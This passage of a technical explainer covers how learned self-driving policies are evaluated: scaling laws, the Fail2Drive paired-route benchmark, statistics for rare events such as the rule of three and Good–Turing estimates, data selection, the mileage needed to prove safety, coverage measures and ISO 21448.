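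*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained networks of the same design on about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and their training compute varied by more than a factor of 100. After being briefly adapted to follow a route, each network drove 30-second simulated scenarios, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed logs, and some was controlled by learned agents that could react.

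The number of failed scenarios $\eta$ fell with training compute $C$ approximately as a power law plus a constant:

$$\eta(C)=aC^{-b}+K_\eta .$$

Because the first term is a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same percentage, which would be 21% if $b$ were 0.1. More compute does not reduce $K_\eta$. The open-loop errors followed a similar curve, and Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

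Waymo attributes the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of networks. Earlier studies compared networks that differed in architecture, size and training objective, each of which can affect open-loop and closed-loop driving differently, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. Both findings can therefore be true. For example, design A might improve from an open-loop error of 0.5 metres and a closed-loop failure rate of 10% to 0.4 metres and 5%, while design B improves from 0.7 metres and 6% to 0.6 metres and 3%. Lower error goes with fewer failures within each design, but the best version of B has a larger error than either version of A and fails less often.

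This explanation is plausible, but Waymo's test makes agreement easier to find. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy causes a collision or makes significantly more or less progress than the human driver. The progress criterion measures imitation, so a network that copies humans better will pass more scenarios even if it has just as many collisions. The networks also received object positions, maps and traffic-light states instead of camera images, so the test leaves out perception failures. In Simchowitz and colleagues' artificial control problem, driving got worse as the held-out loss fell, so agreement is not guaranteed even within one design.

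Open-loop error is therefore a reasonable way to track successive versions of one system, as long as closed-loop tests regularly confirm the trend. It is a poor way to compare two companies' systems, and it does not show how a policy drives when conditions change.

### Fail2Drive: the same road with one thing changed

A policy could score low in an unusual situation because the situation is unusual or because the road is difficult anyway. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) separates these explanations by testing each policy on pairs of routes with the same location, traffic and goal. One route contains only what CARLA's standard scenarios include, and the other adds a single change.

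The benchmark has 100 pairs covering 17 new scenario classes, all in CARLA's Town 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models on every route with three random seeds. They also ran a version of PDM-Lite as the rule-based expert.

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
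| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The average drop for the learned models is 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions instead of camera images, yet it has the largest drop, so poor vision cannot explain all the failures.

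Gerstenecker and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which fell by 1.7% for the expert. This small fall shows that the new scenarios are solvable, but not that rules generalise better than learning, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover these scenarios.

For the four strongest learned models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), the drop in the combined score depended heavily on the kind of change:

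| What the change requires | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Stopping at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | An unknown obstacle in the lane | −33.6% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | An animal instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| No reaction | Roadworks in another lane | −4.4% |

In the blocked-road scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales close every lane, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. The training data contained only obstacles that a car could drive around. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed and hit it, so checking the detections alone would not have revealed the failure. TransFuser++'s combined score for this scenario fell by 26.7%, the smallest fall of the four, while PlanT 2.0's fell by 69.5%.

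The wall scenario is harder. A large wall stands across the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size photograph of a road. The combined score of every model in this analysis fell from around 100 to 0, which means that no run succeeded. The driving score alone can stay well above 0, because a car that crashes still gets credit for the distance it covered. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ didn't react to the wall either, although it has a laser scanner that measures distance and should detect the wall whatever is pictured on it.

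Other pairs isolate individual cues. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were removed, even though the large construction sign remained. Where pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs. SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, but in this scenario it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist, which would have misled anyone relying on its descriptions about the danger.

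### Computing and reading a paired gap

Let $S_0$ be a policy's score on the familiar routes and $S_1$ its score on the shifted ones. The relative gap is

$$g=\frac{S_1-S_0}{S_0}.$$

For SimLingo's success rate, this is $(55.0-79.3)/79.3=-30.6\%$.

A policy that already fails on the familiar routes can have a small gap because its score has little room to fall. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, which makes it look more robust than any other learned model in the test. UniAD's combined score for steering around unfamiliar objects rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. The gap therefore needs to be read together with $S_0$. Averages of relative gaps have the same problem, because a model that scores 7 counts as much as one that scores 90.

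Counting the outcomes of each pair avoids much of this. The following numbers are invented, with 100 pairs and one run per route:

| Outcome of the pair | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on both routes | 50 | 2 |
| Succeeds only on the familiar route | 29 | 3 |
| Succeeds only on the shifted route | 5 | 3 |
| Fails on both routes | 16 | 92 |
| Relative gap in success rate | −30% | 0% |
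| Share of familiar successes lost | 37% | 60% |

The weak policy has no gap, yet it lost three of the five routes it could drive. This 60% loss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five routes. The only sound conclusion is that the policy is too weak for the test to measure its robustness.

The counts also give the uncertainty of the gap. If $b$ pairs succeed only on the familiar route and $c$ only on the shifted one, the standard error of the difference in success rate over $n$ pairs is

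$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

For the strong policy, this is 5.3 percentage points, so its drop of 24 points has a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 34. Splitting the 100 pairs among 17 scenario classes leaves about six pairs in each, too few for a precise figure per class. Some pairs will also change from success to failure by chance, so the evaluator needs repeat runs on the familiar route to measure how often that happens without a shift.

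The meaning of the gap also depends on the familiar route. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, both routes require braking, and the gap measures the effect of the unfamiliar appearance. In the blocked-road and wall scenarios, the familiar route has no obstacle. Their gap combines the effect of unfamiliarity with the extra difficulty of having to stop, so the 53.6% for new behaviour is not directly comparable with the 7.2% for braking. A second comparison route with a familiar vehicle blocking the lane would help separate the two effects.

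### From the simulator to a fleet-trained car

Fail2Drive's routes average 219 metres, which a car covers in about 22 seconds at 10 metres a second. Such short routes make it easy to attribute a failure to one scenario, but they give small steering errors little time to grow, so a policy that passes could still fail on a longer drive. The results therefore mostly concern external shift and provide little evidence of how it combines with self-induced shift.

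Unlike policies trained on fleet data, at least five of the seven models learned from automated drivers inside CARLA, not from people, according to Ling and colleagues' comparison. A commercial fleet log contains far more kinds of obstacle and road, so a policy trained on it might lose less than 22.8%, but real roads also contain far more kinds of change than the 17 scenario classes. The percentages don't transfer to a production car, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that they do. They do argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads. That holds at most for policies built for CARLA, since a policy trained on real camera images could fail on synthetic ones and still drive well on real roads.

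*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edits real images instead of using synthetic ones. It inserts a pedestrian or a stationary car, with its shadow, into the path that the recording car drove, between 0.5 and 2 seconds ahead, and leaves every other pixel unchanged. The policy makes one plan from the original images and one from the edited images. Both plans receive a safety score as if the object were there, and the difference measures how much the policy's reaction helped. Here, a difference near zero is usually a bad result, because it means the plan was no safer with the object visible.

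Four of the six models improved their safety scores by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points by reacting to a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead. The exceptions were NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models. Alpamayo 1.5 improved by 36 points on images from the kind of cameras it was trained with, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. The inserted objects were clearly visible, since a standard object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before planning, and they often mentioned the pedestrian but did not act on it.

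The test scores a single four-second plan, so it cannot show whether the car would brake a moment later. However, the four weakest models reacted no more strongly when the pedestrian was only half a second or a second away. Theodoridis and colleagues improved one of them, ReCogDrive, by training it briefly on edited scenes. It then also braked for unfamiliar objects and in fully real scenes.

None of these tests covers the driving networks of Tesla, Wayve or Waymo's current fleet. The nearest case is openpilot's lane-keeping model, which Gao and colleagues ran unchanged. It passed 19% of turns on AlpaSim, 11% on Odyssey and 3% on HUGSIM. Its developers did not design it for turns at junctions, so these figures measure only its performance outside its operational design domain. A company could build similar pairs from its own logs and run its production network on them. An outside evaluator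 with access to the car and a closed track can stage a simpler pair by fully blocking the road in one run and placing a single familiar vehicle in the lane in the other.

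## Estimating how much rare driving the logs contain

In Fail2Drive, changing one thing on a familiar road often made a policy fail, so it matters how many such situations a fleet log already contains. Outsiders can't count them in a company's private data, but they can make a rough estimate from a few published figures. Similar arithmetic can be used to estimate how much we can conclude from a clean test record and how much more data an improvement would take. Most of these calculations assume that recorded events are independent, but in fleet logs they often aren't.

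### Hours of rare driving

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations in *WOD-E2E*. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each in eleven categories, including construction zones, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris such as furniture on the road. To measure how rare these situations are, they ran their selection rules over 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. That leaves about 2,070 miles, or 0.032% of the total, though the paper reports less than 0.03%.

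Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained policies at NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of ordinary driving. If 0.03% of those hours were rare in Waymo's sense, they would contain

$$8192\times 0.0003\approx 2.5\text{ hours},$$

or about 440 segments of 20 seconds. Spread evenly over the eleven categories, that is 40 segments each.

However, 2.5 hours is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 0.03% is a share of miles, and cars drive slowly through roadworks and crowded junctions. At half the average speed, the same miles would take five hours. The true share could also be higher than 0.03%, because the rules rely on automatic labels for objects and maps and can miss an object that the labelling software failed to detect, and the reviewers only removed segments.

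The same share of a billion miles would be about 320,000 miles, so a very large fleet doesn't lack rare driving in total, but it may still lack particular situations. If a flooded underpass is recorded once per 100,000 miles, NVIDIA's 8,192 hours, which cover about 250,000 miles, should contain 2.5 recordings on average. If the recordings are independent, the chance of having none is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. But if each flood is recorded five times, because several cars pass it, the logs contain 0.5 separate floods on average, and the chance of having none is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%.

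WOD-E2E is also an open-loop benchmark. Experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and a policy scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one, rather than to the path the human drove. The scoring allows a car to leave the road slightly to avoid a falling scooter, a manoeuvre that NAVSIM would penalise heavily.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has met $N$ blocked roads and stopped correctly every time. If its true probability of failure is $F$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-F)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $F$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

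$$(1-F)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad F=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same formula with miles in place of encounters.

After 300 clean encounters, the failure rate could still be 1%. Bounding the rate at one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean encounters, and if blocked roads appear once per 100,000 miles, that requires 300 million miles of driving. Simulators and test tracks can supply encounters faster, but the bound then applies to simulated or staged roads.

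The bound also explains why good results on rare manoeuvres are weak evidence. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, the behaviour-cloned policy had no collisions while reversing once it had trained on more than 5,000 scenes, but reversing was so rare in their data that the results for it varied widely. Zero collisions in 20 reversing cases, for example, would be compatible with a collision rate of 14%.

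All of this requires independent encounters. Suppose the 300 blocked roads were really ten roadworks, each passed 30 times. If the outcome depends only on the site, the test has produced ten results, and the bound is 26% of sites. In practice the outcome also varies between visits. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r},$$

where $m$ is the number of visits per site and $r$ is the correlation between outcomes at the same site. With $m=30$ and $r=0.2$, the 300 encounters are worth about 44, and the bound rises from 1% to about 7%. The correlation could be high in a fleet, because a thousand cars that pass the same roadworks on the same morning run the same network on similar images.

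Human supervision causes a different error. If the driver took over in 20 of the 300 encounters, the other 280 were probably easier, so counting only those makes the car look safer than it is. A cautious evaluator counts each takeover as a failure unless a simulated replay shows that the car would have coped.

### Kinds of event that no car has recorded

The rule of three applies to one named kind of situation. A log can also provide an estimate of how often the car will meet kinds that are missing from it. Suppose the fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, engineers have sorted them by kind, and 1,200 are the only one of their kind. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

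$$\hat M=\frac{n_1}{n}=\frac{1200}{10000}=12\%,$$

where $n$ is the number of events, $n_1$ is the number that are alone in their kind, and $\hat M$ is the estimated share of future events whose kind is not in the log.

If one of the 10,000 events is removed at random, the chance that its kind is absent from the other 9,999 is exactly 12%. The chance that the next event on the road is of a kind absent from the log is almost the same, as long as it comes from the same mix of roads and weather.

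Random variation is small at this sample size. If another 500 kinds appear exactly twice, a 95% interval runs from about 11% to 13%. Duplicate recordings are a bigger problem. Suppose two cars filmed the same event in 600 of the 1,200 cases, and engineers count both recordings. Then $n_1$ falls to 600, $n$ rises to 10,600, and the estimate drops to 5.7%, although the fleet has encountered nothing new. Engineers should count incidents instead of recordings.

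The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of event. It rises if each animal species has its own entry, because an escaped ostrich is then a new kind rather than the same kind as a deer. The 12% covers only events that the fleet's triggers would record. A trigger that fires on hard braking, for example, may miss a car that should have braked but didn't.

Even a small share of unseen kinds of event can matter. If a car meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, and 12% of these are new kinds, it meets a new kind about every 8,300 miles. If one in a hundred of those encounters injured someone, a rate assumed here only for illustration, there would be 120 injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the 2013 rate for American drivers at 77 reported injuries over the same distance. The real injury rate per encounter depends on how well the policy generalises, which the Good–Turing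 estimate doesn't measure.

### How error falls as data grows

Many studies of neural networks have found that error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data $D$:

$$E(D)=aD^{-b},\qquad \frac{D_{\text{half}}}{D}=2^{1/b}.$$

The second expression gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error. If $b=0.2$, the factor is $2^5=32$. If $b=0.1$, it is 1,024.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked with the car maker Li Auto to train networks on between 10,000 and 4 million driving clips (about 30,000 hours for the largest set). The average distance from the human path fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so halving that distance takes about 40 times as much data.

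Naumann and colleagues found that a power law with a floor fitted best. Their networks used current camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command. For the distance from the human position after three seconds, relative to the error after 16 hours of training data, the fit is

$$E(h)=0.543+1.358\,h^{-0.396},$$

where $h$ is the number of hours. The exponent is twice as large as the one Zheng and colleagues measured, but it applies only to the part of the error above 0.543. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.58. According to this fit, unlimited data would reduce the error by only another 7% or so, and it would never halve. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000, and a 5% improvement 273,000.

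These forecasts are probably too optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve to the smaller datasets, they predicted that reaching the final error level would take 4,793 hours of data, but it took 8,192. For turns, they predicted only 2,789 hours.

But the floor depends partly on the network. A network with a larger image encoder reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. For lane changes, which make up only 3% of the data, the reduction was 78%. Doubling the hours without enlarging the network can therefore make data look less useful than it is.

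Neither study found that closed-loop driving kept improving in the same way. In two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, policies that Naumann and colleagues trained on 256 hours of data drove about 1 kilometre between departures from the road, and more data did not increase that distance. They attribute this partly to covariate shift. In the other study, which used 100 reconstructed scenes, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, while gains in safety slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Waymo's researchers found that closed-loop failures kept falling with scale, but their networks received object positions instead of images.

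The curves also say little about rare situations, because lane keeping makes up 92% of NVIDIA's data and dominates the average.

Naumann and colleagues split training and test drives by region so that no stretch of road appeared in both. Otherwise, test scores would partly reflect memory of particular places. But this split does not make the training hours independent of one another. A policy will probably learn less from another thousand hours of commuting on the same routes than from a thousand hours somewhere new.

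### Adding rare clips instead of random ones

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the type of data matters by keeping the total at 2 million clips and raising the share of two types that the policy handled badly. Judging by their labels, these are lane changes towards a side road and moves from a side road onto a main road.

| Type of situation | Clips in training | Average distance from human path |
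|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 m |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 m |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 m |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 1,485 clips: 0.653 m; 2,569 clips: 0.593 m (from 0.786 m) |

Zheng and colleagues added about 17,000 lane-change clips, less than 1% of the training set, and the lane-change error fell by 33%. If the overall power law applied to lane changes, the same improvement from random clips would take about eight times the whole dataset, or some 15 million more clips. The error for the side-road type fell by 25% with fewer than 2,000 extra clips.

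The curve for targeted data was only somewhat steeper than the overall curve, with exponents implied by the table of about 0.27 and 0.20, compared with 0.188 overall. Targeting helps mainly because quadrupling a few thousand clips requires far less new data than quadrupling 2 million. It works only for a type of driving that engineers have already identified, and these results are open-loop.

Zheng and colleagues also removed two types of driving from training, steering around an obstacle on a fast road and queuing to turn. A policy trained on 50,000 clips of other driving did worse on these types than on similar ones it had trained on, but with 2 million clips most of the gap closed. A policy therefore won't always fail on a kind of event that is missing from the log. But both types combine familiar elements, such as high speed and passing an obstacle, so the result can't be extended to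 something like Fail2Drive's wall with a road printed on it.

### Mobileye's argument about the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that rarity is not the only reason rare situations are hard to learn. They write for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems and competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning, and the article ends by directing readers to Mobileye's alternative. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

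In this model, 90% of training examples show one common situation with two equally good actions, and the log records one of them at random. The other 10% cover many rare situations, each with one right action. A small network trains on one example at a time for $T$ steps.

A rare situation with probability $p$ appears about $pT$ times, and each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction. The common examples also push that weight, towards whichever action the driver happened to take, even after the network has correctly learned that both are equally likely. These pushes average zero but add up like a random walk, to a size of about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is then

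$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td},\qquad\text{so learning takes}\qquad T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

A situation that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the $i$-th most common rare situation has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. The share of driving that the network has not yet learned then falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$. A learner that needed only one example of each situation would have an exponent twice as large, $(\beta-1)/\beta$.

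| Tail | Data to halve the unlearned share, if one example is enough | In Mobileye's model |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 4 times | 16 times |
| $\beta=1.25$ (heavier) | 32 times | 1,024 times |

A heavy tail alone therefore slows learning a great deal, and the noise from ambiguous decisions squares the factor.

The model's most doubtful assumption is again independence. The right action in each rare situation can be chosen at random, so learning to stop for a cow doesn't help with a horse. Real situations share features, and the policy from Zheng and colleagues learned something about the two missing types from the rest of its data. The derivation also covers only a network with one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, without proving it, that deep networks do worse. The exponents measured on driving data are larger than 0.1, but they describe average error and can't be used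 to determine what happens in the tail.

### Larger fleets, selection and pretraining

A larger fleet collects more data but doesn't change the exponent. Even if the unlearned share falls as $T^{-0.2}$, ten times the data reduces it by only 37%. The fleet gains more if the new cars drive in different countries and weather, because they record new situations as well as more examples of familiar ones.

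Selection has a stronger effect, even in Mobileye's model. $T$ counts training steps, and engineers decide how often each logged example appears in them. Showing rare examples ten times as often raises $p$ tenfold and cuts the required steps by a factor of about 100, as long as rare examples remain a small part of training. Engineers can do this only if the logs contain at least one rare example.

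Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a systematic version. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the available clips into groups, for instance by city, and uses small trial runs to estimate how the score would rise with $n$ more clips from group $i$:

$$\Delta U_i(n)\approx a_i\big(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the most that the group can add, and $\tau_i$ determines how soon the gains run out. MOSAIC repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. In one experiment it started with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh, and took clips from Las Vegas only when the other cities could add little more.

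The selection method matched random selection on the OpenScene dataset with over 80% fewer added clips. On Navtrain, a dataset already filtered for difficult driving, 2,400 selected clips matched the result of adding all 4,141. Choosing the 4,000 OpenScene clips on which the policy was least certain gave a score of 73.5, compared with 80.4 for 4,000 clips chosen at random.

MOSAIC assumes that each group contributes independently, so the gains can be added together. Dimlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if the groups were poorly separated. The score is NAVSIM's average over many scenes, so the savings may not carry over to the rarest ones. The MOSAIC paper is not a direct reply to Mobileye's article, which appeared a month later.

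Pretraining could help in a different way, by teaching a network about objects and motion before it learns to copy drivers. A logged action shows the network only one of several good choices, while the next video frames contain far more information. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that training a network to predict future images changes how its driving improves with data. *SimScale* (2025) notes that gains from real logs diminish, and adds simulated camera views.

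*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that a video model could train repeatedly on the same 5,500 hours almost as if the data were new. This result is harder to apply to a driving policy because the model generates driving video and does not control a car. Repeating a log also can't add situations that the log lacks. None of these results establishes that pretraining removes the slowdown for rare situations.

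### Miles needed to prove safety

Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. They used the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a 95% confidence level.

| What the test should show | Miles |
|---|---|
| Fatality rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
| Fatality rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
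| Fatality rate significantly below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 5 billion |
| The same, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds | 11 billion |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$. The 5 billion miles give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Less severe outcomes take fewer miles to test. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

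*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates on a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that approximation. It also matters little for the estimate of 5 billion miles, because a fleet with the assumed fatality rate would have about 43 deaths over that distance.

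The assumption of 100 cars has held up less well. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Tesla's fleet is far larger, but its supervised miles reflect the combined performance of the car and the driver. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, and in 2026 the company put its total at over 200 million miles. Even with no deaths, 200 million miles would only show that the fatality rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, and the human benchmark is lower than that limit.

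Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. If a shared software fault caused fatal crashes in pairs, for example during the same snowstorm, the required mileages would double, from 275 million to 550 million and from 8.8 billion to 17.6 billion. Miles on easy roads also can't replace miles in snow.

The calculation also assumes that the driving policy stays the same while the miles are collected. A company that retrains its policy every few months collects miles from many versions, and a new version can fail where an old one succeeded. The company needs evidence that the two versions behave alike in situations that cause crashes, including rare ones it has seldom recorded, before it can count the old miles towards the new version's record.

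## Measuring coverage and finding missing situations

To compare two versions of a policy in rare situations, engineers need to know which rare situations their logs contain. *Coverage* is the share of relevant situations that appear in the data, according to a stated list or measure. The same log's coverage can differ widely depending on the measure used.

### Three measures on one small log

Suppose a log contains six clips, and a network has mapped each one to a point in a *feature space*, where clips the network treats as similar lie close together. Real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions or more, but this example uses two, with invented positions.

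| Clip | Light | Weather | Road | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day | Clear | Motorway | (0, 0) |
| B | Day | Clear | Town | (4, 0) |
| C | Night | Clear | Town | (4, 2) |
| D | Day | Fog | Town | (4, 5) |
| E | Night | Clear | Motorway | (0, 2) |
| F | Day | Clear | Town | (5, 0) |

The simplest measure is a checklist drawn from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a taxonomy for such checklists, with headings such as zones and drivable area. All six values on the checklist appear in the small log, so coverage is 100%. But no car drove on a motorway in fog, which the checklist can't show because it records each value separately.

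Counting pairs of values reveals the gap. Three conditions with two values each have 12 pairs, and the log contains all but two: fog at night and fog on a motorway. Adding one clip of a motorway in fog at night would supply both and raise pair coverage to 100%. The log would still lack two of the eight full combinations, including a motorway in fog by day.

A realistic list is much longer. Ten conditions with four values each give

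$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576\ \text{combinations},\qquad\text{but only}\qquad \binom{10}{2}\times 4^2=720\ \text{pairs of values}.$$

NVIDIA's 8,192 hours of driving would make about 1.5 million 20-second clips, or 1.4 per combination if they were spread evenly, but real driving is always uneven. Covering every pair of conditions is manageable, because each clip contains 45 of the 720 pairs and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. But a policy might fail only when a low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings occur together. That is one of 7,680 possible triples, and covering every pair doesn't guarantee that any clip contains all three conditions.

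Both counts also depend on which conditions the list's writers included. If they left out objects on the road, a mattress in the lane changes neither count. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, discuss a method that generates test scenarios from combinations and note that it depends on expert knowledge.

Distance in feature space needs no list of conditions. Engineers take a set of $m$ new clips at positions $z_j$ and calculate how many lie within a radius $r$ of some logged clip $z_i$:

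$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\big\{\,j:\ \min_i \lVert z_j-z_i\rVert\le r\,\big\}.$$

| New clip | Position | Nearest logged clip | Distance | Covered if $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary town street by day | (4.6, 0.3) | F | 0.5 | Yes |
| Motorway in fog at night | (0, 6) | E | 4.0 | No |
| Town street with festival lights | (7, 4) | D | 3.2 | No |
| Motorway by day, mattress in the lane | (0.3, 0.4) | A | 0.5 | Yes |

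Coverage is 50%, and a radius of 4 would raise it to 100% without any new data. The measure correctly flags the foggy motorway but gets two other clips wrong. It flags the festival street because the lights look unusual, although driving there requires nothing unusual. It misses the mattress, which fills so little of the image that the clip barely differs from one of an empty motorway.

Small objects are also a practical problem. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people label rare things in driving images. For items such as balls and shopping carts, the median bounding box was smaller than 28 by 28 pixels, which is less than 0.04% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image.

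### Balanced drives, unbalanced training data

Coverage also depends on whether engineers count drives, clips or single training examples. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, tried to control coverage when collecting demonstrations. CARLA's autopilot chooses its turns at random, so a program listed every starting point on the map and the manoeuvres possible at the next junction. It then let the autopilot drive for 30 seconds and checked from the car's change of heading whether it had gone left, right or straight. The program kept the recording only if that manoeuvre was still needed from that starting point.

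This produced 448 recordings, balanced by manoeuvre as far as the roads allowed. But training used windows of five frames, and 89.5% of the 236,882 windows showed straight driving. Most of each recording is the approach to a junction and the road after it. If the three manoeuvres had been equally common, each turn would have taken about 5 seconds of a 30-second recording. The error on held-out right turns stayed about twice that on straight driving. Data cleaning left another gap in coverage, because Kieto dropped windows without a clear majority direction, including some in which a car begins to turn.

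Kieto reports seeing the policy trained on these 3.3 hours drive for hours without a collision and cope with an unfamiliar town, but did not measure its driving on fixed routes. The roads were empty, and the policy received a path along the lane from the simulator's map. An earlier policy, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, reportedly crashed in about one run in ten, but the two policies differ in more than coverage. Kieto proposes isolating the effect of coverage by training on subsets of 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours, but does not report running this experiment. The study is good evidence for counting coverage in the units that enter the loss, but it can't establish how much driving improves with better coverage.

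### What the safety standards require

A car can be dangerous even when every component works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers these hazards and identifies machine learning as an area where they are particularly relevant. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults. In ISO 21448, a *triggering condition* is something in a scenario that activates a weakness of the system. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes.

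The standard sorts scenarios into four areas. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current edition, sets a goal for every area except unknown scenarios that are harmless.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: maintain or enlarge | Area 2: improve the system or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: no goal | Area 3: reduce as far as acceptable effort allows |

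Suppose a policy would drive into hay bales that block a road, but nobody has tested it there. That scenario is in Area 3 (unknown and hazardous). A failed test moves it to Area 2 (known and hazardous), and a successful retest after retraining moves it to Area 1 (known and safe). These classifications apply to only one version of the policy. The next version could fail on the same hay bales, so it would need the test again. Silent degradation usually begins in Area 3, because nothing has alerted the developer to the failure.

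ISO does not fix a size for Area 3. Under the 2019 edition, the developer uses industry practice, design measures, systematic analysis or dedicated experiments to argue that the area is small enough. The 2022 edition gives examples of targets, such as no hazardous behaviour during a test of Y hours, where the developer chooses Y. By the rule of three, if a 300-hour test shows no hazardous behaviour, the true rate can still be as high as one hazardous event per 100 hours. A Good–Turing estimate of unseen kinds of event could support the argument, though it doesn't show which of those kinds are dangerous. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after release, and its introduction gives field monitoring of incidents as an example.

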